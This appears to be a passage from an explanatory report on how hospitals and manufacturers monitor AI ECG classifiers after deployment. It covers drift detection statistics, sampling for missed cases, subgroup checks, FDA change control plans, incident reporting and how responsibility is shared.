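The number of flags varies by chance, so the hospital needs limits that determine when to investigate. If it runs the hypothetical tool on 1,000 ECGs a week, it should expect about 116 flags, with a standard error of about 10. A common rule is to investigate any count more than three standard errors from the expected value, which here means fewer than 86 flags or more than 146. If specificity fell from 90% to 85%, the tool would flag about 165 ECGs a week, which is above the upper limit, and the hospital would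 notice almost immediately.

The same chart is nearly useless for detecting missed disease, because only 18 of the 116 weekly flags are true cases. If the tool stopped recognising the disease altogether, it would still raise about 98 false alarms a week, which is within the chart's limits.

Tools that give only a yes-or-no answer, without a score, give the hospital less to monitor. A hospital using Anumana's detector of weak heart pumping can track how often the tool returns each of its three possible results, but it can't see scores gradually moving towards the threshold.

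### Finding the patients the tool missed

Doctors usually order a test for a patient the tool flagged but have no reason to order one for a patient it cleared, so they discover false alarms but not most misses. Missed heart attacks are easier to find, because blood tests and angiograms identify most patients with a blocked artery within days, whatever the software reported.

A hospital can measure the tool's misses directly by testing a random sample of unflagged patients. If the miss rate among unflagged patients is m, the chance of finding no misses in a sample of n is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for m of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If a sample of 300 contains no misses, the miss rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes a sample of about 3,000 with no misses.

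A 1% limit on the share of cleared patients who have the disease is weak when the disease is rare. In the example of 10,000 ECGs, the tool clears 8,840 patients. If 1% of them had the disease, the tool would have missed 88 patients and found 180, a sensitivity of 67%. A limit of 0.1% would mean about nine misses and a sensitivity of 95%. For hidden structural disease, the larger sample needed for that limit would require 3,000 echocardiograms, more than twice as many as the flags generate. The true miss rate among cleared patients in the example is 0.23%, so a sample of 300 of them has about an even chance of containing no misses.

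A hospital that can see the tool's scores can find misses with fewer scans. Suppose 840 of the cleared patients scored just below the threshold, and this group includes 12 of the 20 misses. Scanning 300 of them would find about four misses, while scanning 300 cleared patients at random would find fewer than one. The hospital still needs to scan a sample of patients with low scores, because the tool can give some sick patients very low scores. Even if scans of 300 of the other 8,000 patients found no misses, that group could still contain up to 80.

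A hospital can also list its newly diagnosed patients and check whether the classifier had cleared an ECG from any of them in the previous six months. This costs little and gives the manufacturer real misses to study, but it overstates sensitivity because flagged patients are more likely to get the test that reveals the disease. Suppose the classifier flags 180 of 200 patients who have the disease. If every flagged patient has a scan and doctors find only five of the 20 missed patients some other way, the hospital will calculate a sensitivity of 97% (180 of 185) instead of the true 90%.

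### Reading a fall in PPV

PPV is easier to track, provided that nearly all flagged patients get the confirming test. If doctors scan only the flagged patients who look ill, the measured PPV will be too high.

Suppose the hospital checks PPV after every 200 confirmed results. With an expected PPV of 15.5%, the standard error is

√(0.155 × 0.845 / 200) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

A limit set two standard errors below 15.5% is about 10.4%, so a batch with a PPV of 10% would fall below it, while one with a PPV of 14% would look like ordinary variation. The hospital would need about 2,300 flags, or roughly 20,000 ECGs, to detect a fall to 14% by the same rule.

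Even if the true PPV dropped as far as 10%, a single batch would fall below the 10.4% limit only a little more than half the time, and at least one of two batches would do so about four times in five. A tool that hasn't changed will also cross the limit in about one batch in 40. It's therefore sensible to investigate after one low batch, and to restrict the tool's use after two in a row until someone has found the cause.

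The flag rate helps to narrow down the cause. The next table shows three changes that each lower the PPV to about 10%.

| Change | PPV | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 11.6% |
| Specificity falls from 90% to 83.5% | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| Prevalence falls from 2% to 1.2% | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 55% | 10.1% | 10.9% |

A fall in specificity is easy to recognise because the flag rate jumps. The last two rows are almost identical, but one describes a tool that works as before on a healthier group of patients, and the other describes a tool that misses nearly half of the sick patients. A hospital can't distinguish these cases using only its flagged patients, which is the best argument for paying to test some unflagged patients.

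### What causes drift

The FDA's request for comment lists changes in patients, clinical practice, data inputs and hospital infrastructure as causes of drift, and adds that users' behaviour and new guidelines can also affect a tool. For an ECG classifier, the main causes produce different signs.

| Cause | How it shows | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New ECG machines or filter settings | Sudden change in scores or errors, limited to one machine or department | Stop using the tool on that machine and ask the maker whether it is compatible |
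| Different patients, such as a new screening clinic | PPV changes and the flag rate may barely move | Compare results by clinic, then correct for prevalence |
| Software update, to the classifier or to a system that feeds it | Sudden change on the date of the update | Run the old and new versions on the same recordings |
| Treatment that alters outcomes | Tool appears to overestimate risk, mainly in patients who triggered an alert | Do not recalibrate on those patients |
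| Doctors using the tool differently | Override rate or response time changes but scores do not | Review the workflow |

The filter in an ECG machine removes noise, but it can also smooth out small details of the trace that a network relies on. A doctor may see no difference between two machines' printouts. Charting results separately for each model of machine is worthwhile because a fault on one of ten machines may barely change the hospital's overall figures.

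Treatment distorts monitoring mainly for tools that predict future events, such as the Taiwanese ECG alert for high risk of death. Suppose such a tool correctly estimates that a patient's risk would be 10% without an alert, and treatment prompted by the alert lowers that risk to 7%. A hospital that checks calibration will find that the tool overestimates risk. If the hospital then recalibrates the tool, similar patients will score 7% and may no longer trigger the alert that was protecting them. Tools that detect existing disease largely avoid this problem, because an echocardiogram a week later can check for the same disease.

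### Recalibrate, retrain, pause or withdraw

Recalibration is the right fix when the tool still ranks patients well but its scores are too high or too low. In that case, the AUC stays close to its baseline value, but the average score no longer matches the prevalence. The correction methods described earlier need only local scores and diagnoses. A hospital that sees only a yes-or-no answer can't use them, so it has to ask the maker for a new threshold or stop using the tool on the affected patients.

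A fall in AUC means the network has become worse at separating sick patients from healthy ones, and adjusting the scores will not fix that. If the cause is a new machine or a faulty data feed, the hospital should fix the input. Otherwise the maker has to retrain the network, which takes months and may require a new submission to the regulator.

Pausing the tool makes sense when an error has an unknown cause and could seriously harm patients, or when results are missing or attached to the wrong person. If clinicians were already reading every ECG, the hospital can return to its old routine during a pause. A monitoring company that replaces its technicians with software has no such routine to return to, so it needs to arrange backup readers before removing the technicians. Withdrawal makes sense when repairs have failed, or when the tool works but doesn't change anyone's care.

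Ngwu recommends setting the criteria for each response in advance. The listed triggers include worse calibration, more false alarms and clinically important misses, but Ngwu gives no numerical limits, so the hospital has to choose its own. Limits chosen before deployment are harder to dismiss when the tool is popular.

Someone also needs the power to act on the limits. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk in which Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient safety nonprofit ECRI, asked who has the authority to step in when a tool goes wrong. The article separates three decisions: overriding one result, suspending the tool across a unit and putting it back into use. The treating doctor can override a result at any hour. Suspending the tool can't wait for a monthly committee meeting, so a named person should be on call to make that decision. Putting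 it back into use should require evidence that the repair worked, such as results from a rerun on the recordings that exposed the fault.

Schabacker also doubted that a required human check offers much protection unless the hospital audits it, so the monitoring plan should include the planted errors and override reasons discussed earlier.

### Checking age, sex and ethnicity

A hospital should record a separate baseline for each patient group, because average performance can hide a group for whom the tool works badly. For example, Ozek and colleagues' detector flagged healthy older patients too often, and Viz HCM missed disease more often in women than in men. If a hospital judged both age groups in Ozek and colleagues' study against one expected PPV, the tool would appear to be failing in the older group from the first day.

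Small groups are hard to monitor. If a tenth of patients belong to one ethnic group, a batch of 200 flags will include about 20 of them, and the standard error of their PPV will be about 8 points. Even if none of those 20 patients had the disease, the group's PPV would be within two standard errors of 15.5%. The hospital would need ten batches to measure PPV in that group as precisely as one batch measures it for the whole hospital. Sensitivity takes even longer to monitor. To detect a difference as large as Viz HCM's between men and women, a hospital would need about 90 men and 90 women with confirmed disease, including those the tool missed.

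Tracking more groups also produces more false warnings. A hospital that tracks ten groups, each with a one-in-40 chance of crossing its limit in any month, will get a false warning about every four months. It could use a stricter limit for subgroups, which would slow detection, or check each warning against the next batch before acting.

A lower PPV in one group may only mean that the disease is rarer there. It is fairer to compare how often patients with similar scores in each group turn out to have the disease. Ngwu expects a hospital that finds an important difference to go beyond reporting it and decide whether it needs different data, another threshold, extra safeguards or restricted use. Many hospitals will find that they never recorded patients' ethnicity reliably, and they should fix that during the silent trial.

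### Updating the software without a new submission

Retraining a network changes a medical device, and a significant change normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Congress created an exception in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a maker can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its application, describing the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

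Anumana's clearance of July 2025 is a useful example, because Innolitics' *ECG-AI Low Ejection Fraction (LEF) 12-Lead algorithm (1010)*, a copy of the FDA's letter and the maker's summary, includes the terms. The plan covers updates that improve the detector's performance. For each one, Anumana has to:

- run a retrospective study at several centres, adding at least 20% new data to the validation set
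- show that sensitivity and specificity are each at least as high as in the previous version
- show an improvement in at least one of them, either a higher estimate or a higher lower end of its confidence interval
- tell users about the update through labelling, release notes or another suitable channel.

The second condition protects hospitals from an unannounced change in the balance of errors. Anumana can't release a version that finds more patients but raises more false alarms, even if the company thinks that a good trade. The extra false alarms could leave a hospital short of echocardiogram slots if it had planned them around the old specificity.

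The test is weaker than it looks because it compares estimates, which vary by chance. If a new version is exactly as good as the old one, its sensitivity and specificity each have about an even chance of coming out higher, so it will pass roughly one time in four. If a developer tried five such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 76%. A slightly worse version would pass less often but could still pass. Up to four-fifths of the validation data can also come from earlier rounds, so a developer could gradually tune the software to those patients.

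Under a literal reading, a developer could meet the third condition by running a larger study instead of improving the software. If sensitivity stays the same, testing more patients narrows the confidence interval and raises its lower end. The published terms also apply to overall sensitivity and specificity, so a version that improved results for men and worsened them for women could pass.

The plan doesn't cover every change. Anumana needed the July 2025 FDA submission mainly to make the tool compatible with two more Philips ECG machines, the PageWriter TC30 and TC50. According to the letter, a departure from the plan requires a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a flowchart in the August guidance for deciding when a new submission is required.

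Every update to the classifier makes the hospital's baseline out of date. If the hospital has stored a set of recordings with known diagnoses, it can fix this with little work. It runs both versions on the set and examines only the patients whose result changed, since the others can't explain any difference in error rates. The hospital can ask in its contract for notice of each update and the right to return to the previous version.

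### Incident reports and recalls

US rules require makers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions connected with their devices to the FDA, generally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days. Doctors' offices do not have to report these events, although many ECG screening tools are meant for primary care.

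This reporting system works best for failures that someone notices. The Philips recall and the FDA's findings at iRhythm both concerned events that did not reach a technician or doctor in time, and in each case people could point to a specific fault. Drift is harder to catch this way because a single miss proves little. A tool with 90% sensitivity misses one sick patient in ten when it is working normally, so one miss gives a doctor no reason to think the tool is broken. The problem shows only in the rate of misses, which people don't report.

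The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) criticizes the reporting form for sorting events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, with no field for risks particular to AI. The association suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for mismatches between the training data and the patients. Meanwhile, a hospital can use the free text to record the software version, the ECG machine, the tool's output, whether anyone saw that output, and the final diagnosis. It should also save the ECG recording, because the maker can't reproduce the error without it.

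In August, ECRI (2026) extended its reporting network for device problems to errors involving AI, and by November it had begun to receive reports. Voluntary reports can reveal a fault that several hospitals share, but they can't show how common the fault is because nobody knows how many errors go unreported.

EU rules require more of makers than US rules do. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a maker has to run a surveillance system for as long as the device is on sale, and for a class IIb product such as PMcardio it must update a safety report at least once a year. It has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health. It also has to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This last requirement is better suited to detecting drift than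 the US rules are, but it depends on someone recognising each missed diagnosis as an incident.

If the AI Act's postponed duties come to apply to ECG classifiers, hospitals will also have to monitor the tools, tell the maker about risks and keep the tools' logs for at least six months.

### Who does what

The FDA recommends that makers of AI devices monitor performance after sale, but it has not made monitoring of accuracy a general requirement. In its January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices, it warns that performance "may change or degrade over time" (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*) and says that makers should generally have a monitoring plan. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year,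 but even the final version will only be advice. Congress has told the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment.

Makers and hospitals each tend to emphasise the other's responsibilities. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell", partly because hospitals can't see how the tools work. It wants vendor standards that include performance measures and limits that trigger further evaluation. Awasthi, a vice president at Anumana, writes in *Turning ECG Data into Actionable Insight with AI* (2026) that health systems have to decide who is responsible for oversight. Ngwu holds the institution responsible for authorising and overseeing the tool locally, whatever documents and updates the vendor supplies.

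Monitoring is difficult because hospitals and makers each have only part of the information. Hospitals know which patients turned out to have the disease, but most see too few of them to measure a small change in the tool's performance. A maker can supply hundreds of hospitals and receive no diagnoses from any of them. Anumana's detector runs as a software package inside other companies' record systems, so Anumana may not even see the detector's results. Hospitals and makers could reasonably divide the monitoring according to the information each has.

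| Task | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Give error rates by site, sex, age and ECG machine | Run the silent trial and record the baseline |
| Equipment | List compatible machines and filter settings | Tell the maker before changing machines |
| Accuracy | Combine results from many hospitals and publish them | Collect diagnoses and test a sample of unflagged patients |
| Updates | Test each version and give notice | Log the version and rerun stored recordings |
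| Incidents | Investigate, report to the regulator and warn other customers | Save the recording and report the event |
| Stopping | Repair the software or recall it | Suspend the tool and decide when to restart it |

Sharing diagnoses raises privacy questions and costs money, and a maker has little commercial reason to report that its tool's performance has fallen. A regulator or an independent body may therefore have to collect the data. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse at least 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. On that timetable, hospitals probably won't have useful figures before 2028.

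Small hospitals have the most to gain from pooling monitoring data and staff. The American Hospital Association notes that some rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI tools, and that many have not deployed any as a result. Small clinics also collect data slowly. One that records 50 ECGs a week would need about eight months to collect the 200 flags in the PPV example. Ten such clinics with the same tool and similar patients could collect them in less than a month and share the cost of one analyst.
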